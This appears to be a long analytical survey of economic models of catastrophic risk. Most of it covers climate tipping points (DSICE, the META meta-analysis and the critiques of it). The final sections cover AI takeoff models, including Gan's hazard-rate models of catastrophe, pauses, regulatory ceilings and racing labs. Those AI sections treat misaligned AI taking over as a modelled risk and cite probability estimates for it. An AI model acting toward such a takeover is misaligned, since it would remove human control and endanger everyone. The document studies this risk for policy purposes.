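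When the model includes both risks, the 2005 price falls between the prices it gives for each risk alone, but later prices are more uncertain than with either risk alone. In 2100, the price is below $100 in 1 percent of futures and above $1,700 in another 1 percent. A long economic boom raises emissions and increases the output at stake, so a government that plans for the average price may be badly prepared for a rich, hot future. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of these prices could justify removing carbon from the air, which looks too expensive at the average price.

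### How much of the extra price comes from risk aversion?

A tipping point could raise the carbon price even if nobody minded risk, because it adds to expected damage. *The risk-adjusted carbon price* derives a formula with separate adjustments for precaution, insurance and hedging, although it represents climate feedbacks as skewed probability distributions. DSICE has no such formula, but Cai and colleagues solve the model for different values of γ, which allows a rough comparison.

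In one case, the tipping event reduces output by exactly 10 percent and unfolds over 5 years, with a hazard of 0.25 percent per degree, no growth risk and ψ = 1.5. The price is $94 without tipping. With tipping, it is $275 when γ is 2 and $349 when γ is 10. Tipping therefore adds $181 or $255, and the stronger risk aversion accounts for $74 of the $255, or 29 percent. When the transition takes 200 years on average, stronger risk aversion accounts for $21 of the $101 that tipping adds.

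Risk aversion matters more if the size of the loss is also unknown. When the final loss could be 2.25, 10 or 17.75 percent, the price in the 5-year case rises from $285 to $413 as γ goes from 2 to 10. The stronger aversion accounts for about 40 percent of the extra price. These shares somewhat understate the full effect, because a planner with γ = 2 already dislikes risk.

When growth is also uncertain, a planner with risk aversion γ = 2 sets the carbon price at about $157 with the main case's tipping event and $86 without it, so tipping adds about $71. With γ = 10, it adds $63. Greater risk aversion makes the planner keener to avoid tipping, but also more worried about a poor future in which there is less to lose. In this case, the extra price comes mainly from expected damage and the willingness to pay now for later benefits, and only partly from the insurance motive.

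### Five tipping points that affect each other

In 2016, Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, replaced the single event with the five from the expert survey, each with its own hazard, damage and transition time. Lontzek's slides list the default values:

| Event | Hazard per year and degree | Final loss of output | Transition time |
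|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the Atlantic circulation | 0.063% | 15% | 50 years |
| Melting of the Greenland ice sheet | 0.188% | 10% | 1,500 years |
| Disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet | 0.104% | 5% | 500 years |
| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | 0.163% | 5% | 50 years |
| Lasting shift in El Niño | 0.053% | 10% | 50 years |

If all five events ran their full course, the economy would lose about 38 percent of its output, in addition to the ordinary damage. The hazards add up to 0.57 percent a year for each degree above the 2010 temperature. That is more than twice the 0.25 percent in the 2015 model, although both rates come from the same survey.

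The events also change each other's odds. The hazard of event i is

Bᵢ = bᵢ · (1 + sum of fⱼᵢ over the events j that have already happened)

where fⱼᵢ is the effect of event j on event i. Greenland's melting raises the hazard of an Atlantic collapse by 162 percent, and a shift in El Niño triples the hazard for the Amazon. Some effects go the other way. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation lowers Greenland's hazard by 24 percent.

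In this formula, one tipping event has its full effect on the probability of another as soon as it begins. Melting in Greenland therefore makes a collapse of the Atlantic current more likely from the first year, although the meltwater that disturbs the current would arrive over 1,500 years. The model phases in the damage gradually but applies the interactions immediately, which probably exaggerates the early risk of a cascade.

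Cai and colleagues report that the carbon price in 2010 rises from $15 to $116 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The best policy ends emissions by mid-century and keeps warming below 1.5 °C. The price can also jump when a tipping event occurs, rather than fall as it does in the 2015 model, because that event may make others more likely and the planner still has reason to prevent them.

Lontzek's slides attribute the whole increase to interacting tipping points, and Cai's review largely does too, but the original abstract also credits the change in preferences. In the 2017 model, a higher ψ alone multiplies the price by 2.5. If it has a similar effect here, the tipping points account for a factor of about three in the eightfold increase.

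The slides also show how the price depends on the assumptions, in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide:

| Transition times | High damage | Default damage | Low damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (a fifth of the default) | 166 | 145 | 94 |
| Default | 145 | 116 | 77 |
| Long (five times the default) | 75 | 62 | 50 |

Longer transition times reduce the price by almost half, while more pessimistic expert views of the interactions add only $5. Shortening Greenland's transition time from 7,500 towards 300 years as the planet warms changes the price by only $2. Cai notes that Nordhaus (2019) also found a small contribution from Greenland, as the five-event model does when the interactions are switched off. With interactions, Greenland matters more as a possible trigger for tipping the Atlantic circulation, which causes larger and earlier damage.

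The best policy also seems to depend on which system tips. *Essays in stochastic modeling with applications to economics* (Lin, 2026) models Greenland and thawing permafrost in a continuous-time version of DSICE. Permafrost affects the best policy more because thawing releases methane, which causes further warming and more thawing. In the model, the best policy lowers warming by 0.7 °C and climate damage by more than 30 percent by 2100, compared with no additional climate policy.

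In 2015, Lontzek and colleagues were more sceptical about methane. They cited assessments that it would add at most about 10 percent to warming over a century, and criticised Lemoine and Traeger for letting it take effect all at once. Whether permafrost deserves more attention than Greenland therefore depends on how much methane it releases and how quickly.

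## Meta-analysis: combining eight climate tipping points in one model

The simulations in the last two sections produce very different cost estimates for tipping points, but they also differ in their climate equations, discount rates and assumptions about damage, so averaging their results would not give a reliable figure. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner instead rebuilt the published models of tipping points as parts of a single new model, so that all of them run under the same assumptions.

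### Why ordinary meta-analysis fails

In medicine, a meta-analysis might combine ten trials of the same drug. Every trial estimates the same effect, so a weighted average is more reliable than any one of them. Studies of permafrost and the Greenland ice sheet estimate different effects, so their average means very little. A government that wants to know the combined cost needs something closer to a sum.

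Adding up damage estimates from separate studies is misleading if the studies use different models. Cutting the discount rate from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the social cost of carbon in DICE by a factor of 15, so if one study uses 5 percent and another uses 1 percent, the second will dominate the total whatever it assumes about tipping. Studies also assume different emissions, and some report the damage from one more tonne while others report total damage. One tipping point can also make another more likely or more costly, and these interactions cannot be measured by studying each tipping point separately.

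Dietz and colleagues found 52 papers that model the economic effects of at least one climate tipping point. They judged that only 21 had a basis in physical science and that the rest were too stylised to calibrate. Their examples of stylised modelling are the sudden jump in climate sensitivity in Lemoine and Traeger, the assumed loss of output in Lontzek and colleagues, and the permanent loss of welfare in Gjerde and colleagues. None of these three models is used in the combined estimate, although the later version of DSICE with five tipping points is used for the Amazon.

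### A shared core and eight modules

The new model, META (Model for Economic Tipping point Analysis), calculates what happens to the climate and to people's consumption under a fixed scenario for emissions, population and economic growth without climate damage. It has no planner who chooses the best policy.

The model's core converts emissions into concentrations of carbon dioxide and methane, and these into global temperature and sea level. It then translates global temperature into national temperatures and estimates the damage from heat and rising seas in each of 180 countries. To find the social cost of carbon, Dietz and colleagues run the model twice, the second time with extra emissions in 2020. They divide the loss of welfare by the extra tonnes emitted and convert the result into dollars.

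Each tipping point is a module that takes a variable from the core and returns a change in another. The permafrost module, for example, takes the temperature and returns the carbon dioxide and methane that thawing soil releases, which the core adds to the year's emissions. Dietz and colleagues kept the original modellers' equations and parameters where they could. If a study had modelled only the effects of tipping, they added its probability from the scientific literature.

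The table lists the eight tipping points and how much each one alone changes the social cost of carbon.

| Tipping point | How it enters | What it changes in the core | Effect on the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thawing permafrost | Continuous feedback | Carbon dioxide and methane | +8.4% |
| Release of methane from ocean hydrates | Random event | Methane | +13.1% |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice and snow | Continuous feedback | Absorbed sunlight | −1.7% |
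| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | Random event | Carbon dioxide | +0.1% |
| Melting of the Greenland ice sheet | Continuous process | Sea level | +1.8% |
| Disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet | Random event | Sea level | +2.9% |
| Slowdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation | Random event | National temperatures | −1.4% |
| Variability of the Indian summer monsoon | Continuous process with random variation | India's output | +1.3% |
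| All eight together | | | +24.5% |

The four random events work like tipping in DSICE, with a hazard that rises with temperature. The other four have no triggering event. Permafrost, for example, thaws a little more with each tenth of a degree, so the modeller calibrates the rate of thaw instead of a probability. Dietz and colleagues defined tipping broadly to include gradual and reversible changes, because a narrower definition would have excluded some of the most expensive processes. Several of the eight would not count as tipping points under the strict definition in the first section.

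### What the combined model finds

Without tipping points, the expected social cost of carbon in the main specification is $52.03 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With all eight, it is $64.80, or 24.5 percent more. Permafrost and ocean methane hydrates account for almost nine tenths of the increase. These hydrates are ice-like deposits under the seabed that trap methane and may break down as the water warms.

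Two tipping points, the slowdown of the Atlantic circulation and the melting of Arctic ice and snow, lower the social cost of carbon. A slower Atlantic circulation carries less heat north, which spares some countries part of their warming. Modeling the Arctic melt corrects the baseline. Standard estimates of climate sensitivity assume that melting ice and snow amplify warming by a constant amount, but the amplification weakens as less ice is left to melt, so the long-run temperature is lower than those estimates imply.

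Amazon dieback has a surprisingly small effect in META, releasing only 50 billion tonnes of carbon over 50 years, or about five years of current emissions. The version of DSICE that supplied the module also included an assumed 5 percent loss of world output from dieback, which META leaves out. It also leaves out the loss of species and of anything else the forest provides, because no study had modelled these losses.

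The separate effects also add up to 24.5 percent, so interactions between the tipping points don't change the total. This is partly a coincidence. The six tipping points that raise costs reinforce each other slightly, with a combined effect of 28.9 percent compared with a sum of 27.6 percent, but the two that lower costs cancel this out. META includes 44 of the 56 possible effects of one tipping point on another. Some of these work through temperature, and the rest use estimates from the expert survey by Kriegler and colleagues.

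Tipping points raise the social cost of carbon in 98 percent of countries but hardly change inequality between countries. With tipping points, emissions that would otherwise cause 2 °C of warming cause 2.3 °C, and the sea rises 61 percent more.

### A modest average and a long tail

The figure of 24.5 percent is the average of 10,000 runs with randomly drawn parameters and tipping events. Tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by less than 18.8 percent in half of the runs and by less than 22.5 percent in three quarters of them, but by more than 132 percent in the highest 0.5 percent. The average is higher than the increase in most runs because a few very large increases raise it. For example, if the increase is 20 percent in 90 runs and 120 percent in another ten, the average is 30 percent.

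Dietz and colleagues also report a chance of about 10 percent that tipping points at least double the social cost of carbon. They base this on a separate, larger set of 32,000 runs, in which they also vary the emissions scenario, the versions of the modules, the discounting and the way damage accumulates. In this set, tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by 42.8 percent on average, and 95 percent of the runs lie between −0.3 and +186 percent. Stoerk puts the chance of a tripling at about 2 percent in a recorded talk, FOSDEM's *Model for Economic Tipping point Analysis (META)* (2025).

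Some of this tail comes from physical uncertainty, since the hydrates' effect on the social cost of carbon ranges from 4.1 to 49.2 percent depending on how much methane they release.

The tail also depends on how much people dislike risk. In the main specification, an extra dollar is worth 2.8 times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. If modellers raise this to four times, the average increase from tipping grows to 58.2 percent, while the median increase is 22 percent, because the few runs in which people end up very poor then dominate the average.

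The largest effect comes from an unsettled question in economics, which is whether a hot year costs a country some of that year's income or permanently sets back its growth. META calculates this year's damage from a mixture of two incomes:

y = φ · y_scenario + (1 − φ) · y_actual

Here y_scenario is last year's income in a world without climate damage, and y_actual is last year's income after damage. Suppose warming reduces income by 1 percent every year. If φ is 1, no loss carries over to the next year, and income stays 1 percent below the scenario. If φ is 0.5, as in the main specification, the gap settles at about 2 percent. If φ is 0, every loss carries over in full, and the gap reaches 39 percent after 50 years and keeps growing. In that case the social cost of carbon is thousands of dollars, and tipping points raise it by a further 87 percent.

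The 10 percent chance of a doubling therefore combines uncertainty about the climate with disagreement about economics and values. The modellers chose how to weight these. For φ, they gave equal weight to every value between 0 and 1 because the evidence did not favour any of them.

### Why single studies find larger effects

Lontzek and colleagues' single tipping event raises the carbon price by about half, and the five events in the later DSICE paper, together with a change in preferences, raise it almost eightfold. Much of the difference from META comes from how the models represent harm. In DSICE, a tipping event destroys a given share of output. In META, only the monsoon affects output directly. The other seven tipping points change temperature or sea level, and the ordinary damage functions convert that change into economic losses. This makes each step easier to check against evidence,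 but it leaves out any harm from these seven that doesn't come through temperature or sea level.

Percentages also depend on the starting price, so a smaller percentage increase can be a larger cost. META's increase is about $13 per tonne of carbon dioxide, while the increase in Lontzek and colleagues' model is only about $5, from a starting price of $10. This comparison is rough because the two models price emissions in different years.

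### The exchange with Keen and colleagues

Dietz and colleagues also offer a simple damage curve for use in other models. In it, tipping points reduce world consumption by about 1 percent at 3 °C of warming, the figure Barrage and Nordhaus adopted, and by about 1.4 percent at 6 °C.

Keen, Lenton and colleagues called the second figure inconceivable in their 2022 paper *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*. The Earth was last 6 °C warmer about 40 million years ago, and they argue that a world economy in such a climate would lose far more than 1.4 percent. They also object to some of the source studies, especially one that found a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation would raise world output. They cite research that predicts a catastrophic fall in food production instead. Timothy Lenton had himself co-authored the study behind META's Amazon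 module.

Much of their letter concerns a formula that Dietz and colleagues borrowed for a sensitivity test. It estimates "non-market" damage, such as harm to health and ecosystems. Damage grows with the square of warming, and a single point sets the curve, a loss of 2 percent at 2.5 °C, so the loss reaches 100 percent only at 17.7 °C. Keen and colleagues say the 2 percent came from environmental spending in the mid-1990s, when the planet had warmed by 0.5 °C. A curve set by a 2 percent loss at 0.5 °C would reach 100 percent at about 3.5 °C.

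In *Reply to Keen et al*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) answer that most of their analysis leaves out non-market damage. They say the critics' alternative curve wrongly treats all American environmental spending in the 1990s as a response to climate change. They also note that the 1.4 percent is only what tipping points add to the other damage from warming, which is much larger. They agree that their numbers are probably too low, as their original abstract said, because the literature omits some tipping points, some links between them and some kinds of harm. They still consider the model informative and a framework that others can extend.

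The reply is convincing on non-market damage, because including it in the 2021 results only raises the effect of tipping points from 24.5 to 26.9 percent. It is less convincing on the damage curve. Even when the curve is treated as an addition to other damage, it implies that going from 3 to 6 °C adds only 0.4 percent of consumption to the cost of tipping, and the missing kinds of harm are likely to matter most at 6 °C. Other modellers can use the curve with some caution at 2 or 3 °C, but not at 6 °C.

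Stoerk concedes in the FOSDEM talk that a partial estimate can make a gigantic problem look small. But he argues that governments weigh costs and benefits anyway, and that they use zero for tipping points if nobody gives them a number.

### Revisions up to 2026

Because the modules are separate, researchers can replace one without rebuilding the rest. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of META 2021* lists a May 2022 update to the Antarctic module, along with a correction to the Atlantic module, which had been running with the wrong parameters. The team also moved the model from an Excel spreadsheet to the programming language Julia.

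Stoerk, Rising and colleagues revised META more extensively in 2025 for *Global methane action pays for itself at least six times over*, a study of cuts in methane emissions. They replaced the West Antarctic module with one for the whole Antarctic ice sheet, which reproduces the behaviour of detailed ice sheet models. They also revised the hazard rates for the Atlantic circulation and for methane hydrates, but left hydrates out of the standard runs because they considered a release unlikely. In the talk, Stoerk says the science on hydrates had become less clear since the first version.

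After these changes, only two of the four random events remain in the standard runs, the slowdown of the Atlantic circulation and the dieback of the Amazon. Antarctica now melts continuously in the model, as Greenland does. As modellers learned more about the physics of the ice, they no longer needed a hazard rate to represent its melting.

Removing hydrates also weakens the claim that the 2021 estimate is a lower bound. Hydrates contributed 13.1 of the 24.5 percentage points, so without them the original model would give an increase of about 11 percent. The harms the model omits may well outweigh this reduction, but nobody has yet measured them.

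The tail has probably become shorter too. In the 2021 version, tipping points increased the spread of consumption in 2050, relative to its average, by 79 percent. In the 2025 version, they raise average climate damage in that year from 3.1 to 3.5 percent of consumption, but raise its standard deviation only from 1.4 to 1.5. Other parts of the model also changed, but hydrates probably account for much of the difference. Hydrates still greatly increase the social cost of methane, which is $6,307 per tonne without tipping points, $7,381 with the standard ones and $23,319 if hydrates are included.

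Changes to the model's core have a much larger effect than tipping points do. Stoerk and colleagues put the social cost of carbon dioxide at $309 per tonne, almost five times the 2021 figure. They discount the future at about 2.5 percent a year, while the earlier settings imply about 4 percent at the same rate of growth. They also include non-market damage and set φ to 0.25, which would widen the long-run gap in the example above from 2 to almost 4 percent.

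Other researchers have concentrated on the Atlantic circulation, whose module Keen and colleagues found least believable. Schaumann and Alastrué de Asenjo (2025), in *Weakening AMOC reduces ocean carbon uptake and increases the social cost*, added the carbon dioxide that the ocean no longer absorbs when the circulation weakens. This raises the social cost of carbon by about 1 percent. The cooling that a weaker circulation brings to the Northern Hemisphere lowers it by about the same amount, so the addition could turn the apparent benefit into a cost.

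Hansen, Alastrué de Asenjo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of AMOC-induced temperature patterns on the global social cost*, re-examined the temperature effect. The climate projections behind META's national temperatures already include some weakening of the circulation, so adding the module counts part of it twice. After correcting for this, they still find that the temperature changes lower the social cost of carbon. The reduction comes only from a lower global average temperature, and the way the cooling is distributed between countries partly offsets it.

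### What a structural meta-analysis requires

Dietz and colleagues call their method structural meta-analysis. It needs a shared core with variables that every module can read and change. In META, the main shared variable is temperature. Each module also needs a switch so that the modeller can compare runs with and without that module while keeping all other assumptions the same.

The method also needs several independent modules for each mechanism, but META has three for permafrost, two for methane hydrates and only one for each of the other six tipping points. The three permafrost studies give similar results, which is some reason to trust them. The two hydrate studies contain scenarios that differ by a factor of twelve, which is a reason for caution. With only one study, a modeller can vary its parameters but can't tell whether another team would have built the module differently. For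 example, Ecosyste.ms' *META 2021* lists four versions of the Atlantic slowdown, all of which lower the social cost of carbon.

Modules that draw on the same evidence are not independent. The hazard rate for the Amazon and many of the links between tipping points come from the same expert survey, conducted in 2005 and 2006. Rebuilding the modules in one model makes them consistent with each other but adds no information about how likely the tipping points are.

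Most AI takeoff models track compute, algorithms and research labour, which could form part of a shared core. But Davidson's model, the AI Futures Project's model, Gan's model and Epoch AI's GATE each have their own structure, and none includes the others as modules. To combine them in the same way, a modeller would need a common measure of capability, which is harder to define than temperature. An interruption module could then take the level of capability as input and return a cut in compute. A catastrophe module would need an additional variable for the harm done, which a model that tracks only the speed of AI progress lacks. The modeller would also have to check where each hazard rate came from. For instance, Gan's chance of catastrophe is based on the AI Futures Project's worked example, so the two would count as one source.

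## AI models with and without a hazard rate

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the AI model closest in form to DICE. Like DICE, it has a planner who divides output between consumption and investment, but it models computing instead of the climate. None of its three modules or two optional add-ons represents a disaster.

### GATE: investment, compute and automation

The first module converts money into effective compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. At the price of one H100, the leading AI training chip when Epoch AI built the model, a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. Research lowers this cost by improving hardware and software. Each follows the same equation:

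yearly growth of efficiency = θ · (efficiency)^(−φ) · (research spending)^λ

Here θ is the productivity of research, and λ determines how strongly progress responds to spending. A positive φ means improvements become harder to find as the technology matures. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware benefits only new chips.

The planner cannot expand the stock of chips at will. Doubling a purchase of new compute more than doubles its cost, because suppliers need time to grow. Chips also lose value quickly, and the heat they give off limits how much compute the planet can use.

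The second module turns effective compute into work. Training creates an AI model, and inference runs it. More training lets AI take over more kinds of task, and more inference adds "digital workers" for the tasks that AI can already do. Up to a point, extra inference can also make up for a smaller training run:

capability = training compute × ι^(1/m)

ι is the factor by which the model's computation per task increases, and m is between 1 and 2. With a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, a hundredfold increase in computation per task and m = 2, the model performs as if it had 10³¹ FLOP of training.

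The third module is a standard growth model in which AI, people and capital produce output. The user chooses whether workers whose tasks are taken over by AI move straight to other tasks or leave the labour force for good. Part of the output pays for more chips and research, which feed back into AI development.

Epoch AI lists many limitations of *GATE*. The model leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, so its growth forecasts may be too low. It also leaves out shortages of training data, so its forecasts of automation may be too early. It models a single planner instead of competing companies, and it represents limits on electricity supply and chip-making capacity only as rising costs of expansion. The list does not include catastrophes, wars or forced halts.

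One optional add-on models uncertainty, but only about how much compute it takes to automate a given share of tasks. Like the threshold in Lemoine and Traeger's model, this amount is fixed but unknown, and the planner learns it from experience. Here, however, the planner is waiting for a benefit, and the uncertainty is likely to reduce investment. Users can study a government limit on AI by capping the size of training runs. The simulation then gives the cost of the limit but not the probability that a government would impose it.

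### The AI Futures Model and its range of dates

The *AI Futures Model* (2026), by Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. These include the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and later top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan, who consulted the forecasts in October 2026, reports medians of 9 to 18 months for the time between these two milestones, and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

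A slow takeoff leaves more time for an interruption. At an illustrative interruption hazard of 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one interruption is 7 percent during an 18-month takeoff and 54 percent during a 15.5-year takeoff. Readers cannot tell from a percentile alone whether a slow forecast reflects weak feedback in AI research or an allowance for wars, supply failures and regulation. If the forecast already allows for these interruptions, adding a separate interruption hazard counts them twice.

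The AI Futures Project also discusses pauses as a policy choice for governments. Its proposals for the United States include a temporary halt to capability research and a limit on each company's monthly risk. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the group's more ambitious Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. A constant hazard rate would describe such a pause poorly, because the pause's timing depends on negotiations and how capable AI has become.

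### Capability and safety knowledge in Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models AI takeoff with a risk of catastrophe in a series of working papers from October and November 2026. He cites Cropper, Clarke and Reed, and Tsur and Zemel as precedents for a hazard that depends on a stock the planner controls. Gan's planner controls a stock of AI capability, which raises the hazard, and a stock of safety knowledge, which lowers it.

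Capability, F, follows the equation from the first section, dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε, where K is compute and x is the share of it in capability research. The hazard of catastrophe is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · exp(−S)

The function h(F) is the state hazard per month, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is now the stock of safety knowledge, meaning methods for aligning AI systems with their developers' intentions, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. Gan measures this stock by the protection it provides, so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both hazards at every later level of capability.

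Safety research adds to this stock:

dS/dt = σ · [0.5 + 0.5 · √(s/0.05)]

Here s is the share of compute used for safety research, which is 5 percent in a takeoff at full speed. At that share, S grows by σ = 0.086 a month, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of the later hazard. Half of this learning needs no extra compute, since a lab also learns from the models it has already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so devoting all compute to safety research makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

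### Why slowing down can add danger

If safety research achieves nothing, S stays at zero. Slowing down then adds state hazard, because the lab spends longer at each level, but leaves step hazard unchanged, because the lab still crosses the same levels. The same happens in the warming example in the first section. If safety research works, both hazards are multiplied by exp(−S), and a slower lab reaches each level with more safety knowledge.

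For example, if a lab cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute, the takeoff lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. At the start, each step of capability takes 41 percent longer and the lab has no extra knowledge, so the state hazard per step is higher. By the end, compute has grown and each step takes only 12 percent longer. The lab has also had four more months to learn, which cuts both the state hazard and the step hazard by 30 percent. Because each step still takes longer, the state hazard per step is only about 22 percent lower than at full speed.

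The table shows by how many percentage points five rules change the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario. In both columns he scales the hazards so that the chance is 75 percent at full speed.

| Rule | If safety research works as assumed | If it achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit capability research to 7.7% of compute and raise safety research to 25% | −59 | +5 |
| Pause for 12 months and use the freed compute for safety research | −55 | −5 |
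| Pause for 12 months and use all compute to serve customers | −12 | −4 |
| Let capability research use only the model of 21 months earlier | −7 | +17 |
| Move compute from customers to safety research without slowing down | −29 | 0 |

Restricting researchers to an old model works badly because it slows the lab most near the end, when the state hazard is highest. The pauses help even if nobody learns anything, because compute keeps growing. If a lab pauses for the first 12 months, the wait adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard because its model is still fairly harmless. The lab then has four times as much compute and passes through the dangerous levels faster, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.201. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8. The reduction also depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If rapid jumps are disproportionately dangerous, catching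 up quickly could add risk.

To value delay when safety research does work, Gan considers a lab that pauses and then continues along the same path at the same pace:

value of a month = σ · A − w

A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model. At the start, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It turns negative in month 15.9, because by then the current model is dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

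### Where the numbers come from

Gan describes his numbers as a scenario and not as estimates. The table separates the AI Futures Project's judgments from his own assumptions.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
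| Delay before a rival catches up | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Share of the hazard in the upper half of the capability scale | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Split between state and step hazard at full speed | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Growth in safety knowledge, σ | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |

At full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, when the lab crosses the upper half of the capability scale. The hazard rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. At that final rate, a catastrophe would have a 70 percent chance of happening within a month. The rise is steep because of the assumed shape of the hazard. A much flatter curve could fit the same cumulative probability, as is also true of the expert survey behind DSICE.

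The value of σ is based on even less evidence. Gan represents the system of assessors and caps as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share and compute does not grow. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent only if the year of research removes about 64 percent of the later hazard, which gives σ = 0.086. If the AI Futures Project had judged the chance to be 60 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would give 0.037. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

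### Can a regulator promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline?

Gan's main result concerns a regulator that has to make two promises without knowing how productive safety research is. The first is that the hazard will never exceed 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The second is that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead.

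The final AI model is the hardest to keep under the ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. S must therefore reach at least ln 57, or 4.05. With all compute in safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month, so the lab needs at least

4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months

The deadline allows 30 months, made up of 18 months for a full-speed takeoff and 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both commitments.

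A productivity of 0.57 would not be enough in practice, because a lab that put all its compute into safety research would never advance. Gan therefore tests a policy he calls "learn-then-replay", in which the lab does only safety research for 12 months and then follows the full-speed path a year late. Because compute has quadrupled by then, capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. The lab can keep both promises with this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has not found a policy that works or proved that none exists.

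At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers get no AI services for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If the regulator can rule out any productivity lower than assumed, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning reduces that loss to 4.1 percent and also leaves a risk of about 8 percent.

These thresholds are sensitive to the judgment behind σ. If that figure were 60 percent instead of 40 and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum learning time would be about 31 months, slightly more than the deadline allows. The policy also depends on early knowledge staying useful. If half of it no longer applied by the end of the takeoff, safety research would have to be 7 percent more productive than assumed.

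A monthly ceiling on the hazard can also leave the total risk high. A hazard of 0.049 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. Gan simulates a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling when safety research is half as productive as assumed. The slowdown delays the lab by 25 months and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 82 percent, because the lower hazard lasts much longer. Gan rescales the hazards here to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent. Without rescaling, the ceiling reduces the risk from 94 to 88 percent, but the delay is even longer.

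The 75 percent figure covers only the takeoff period, on the assumption that the danger ends when AI dominates the top experts, for example because a system still under human control can then help align its successors. In DSICE, by contrast, the hazard continues as long as the planet stays warm.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Gan cites lower probabilities from two other sources. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues report medians of 5 to 10 percent.

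These figures are hard to compare because they refer to different events and periods. A 75 percent chance over 18 months is an average hazard of 0.92 a year. A 25 percent chance spread evenly from 2022 to 2100 is an average hazard of 0.004 a year. If the same 25 percent fell entirely within one 18-month takeoff, the hazard would average 0.19 a year. To estimate a hazard rate, a forecaster therefore needs to know when people expect the danger as well as how likely they think it is.

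When Gan repeats his calculation with a full-speed risk of 25, 10 or 5 percent, the productivity thresholds remain 0.57 and 0.69 because he lowers the ceiling in proportion, to 0.010 a month at 25 percent and 0.002 at 5 percent. The final hazard is therefore always 57 times the ceiling. If a regulator instead kept the ceiling fixed at 0.049, the minimum productivity under the same formula would fall from 0.57 to about 0.35 at a risk of 25 percent, and to about 0.11 at 5 percent.

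The assumed hazard rate also determines how much a safety policy achieves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) studies a rule that moves compute from customers to safety research, especially early in the takeoff. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent if the hazard rate is high, or from 25 to 14 percent if it is low. It removes about half of the cumulative hazard in both cases, but it prevents more than twice as many catastrophes when the hazard rate is high.

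### Competing labs and growing compute

The models so far assume that the lab does what the regulator asks. In his paper on racing labs, Gan lets three labs choose their own pace. They finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4 percent chance of catastrophe.

Each lab underrates the danger because it counts only its own losses, like the ten countries that set their own carbon taxes in the theory section. It also hopes to win customers by finishing first, and this competition explains most of the haste. At the racing pace, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A lab that was only impatient and indifferent to the other labs' losses would reject a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075. Competition has to account for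 the difference, although Gan fits its strength to a racing speed that he assumes.

He also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so the labs in the model race as fast as before.

Learn-then-replay depends on Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs or governments do. If compute doubled only every two years, capability research would need 35 percent of compute after the year of learning instead of 12.5 percent, leaving less for safety research and customers.

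Growing compute makes a pause between countries harder to sustain. In the paper on agreements, Gan considers a rival that starts six months behind. If the leader pauses and the rival secretly continues, the rival needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years in, because it has more chips. As each side has less time to respond to cheating, they need more monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still short of the five years Plan A would require.

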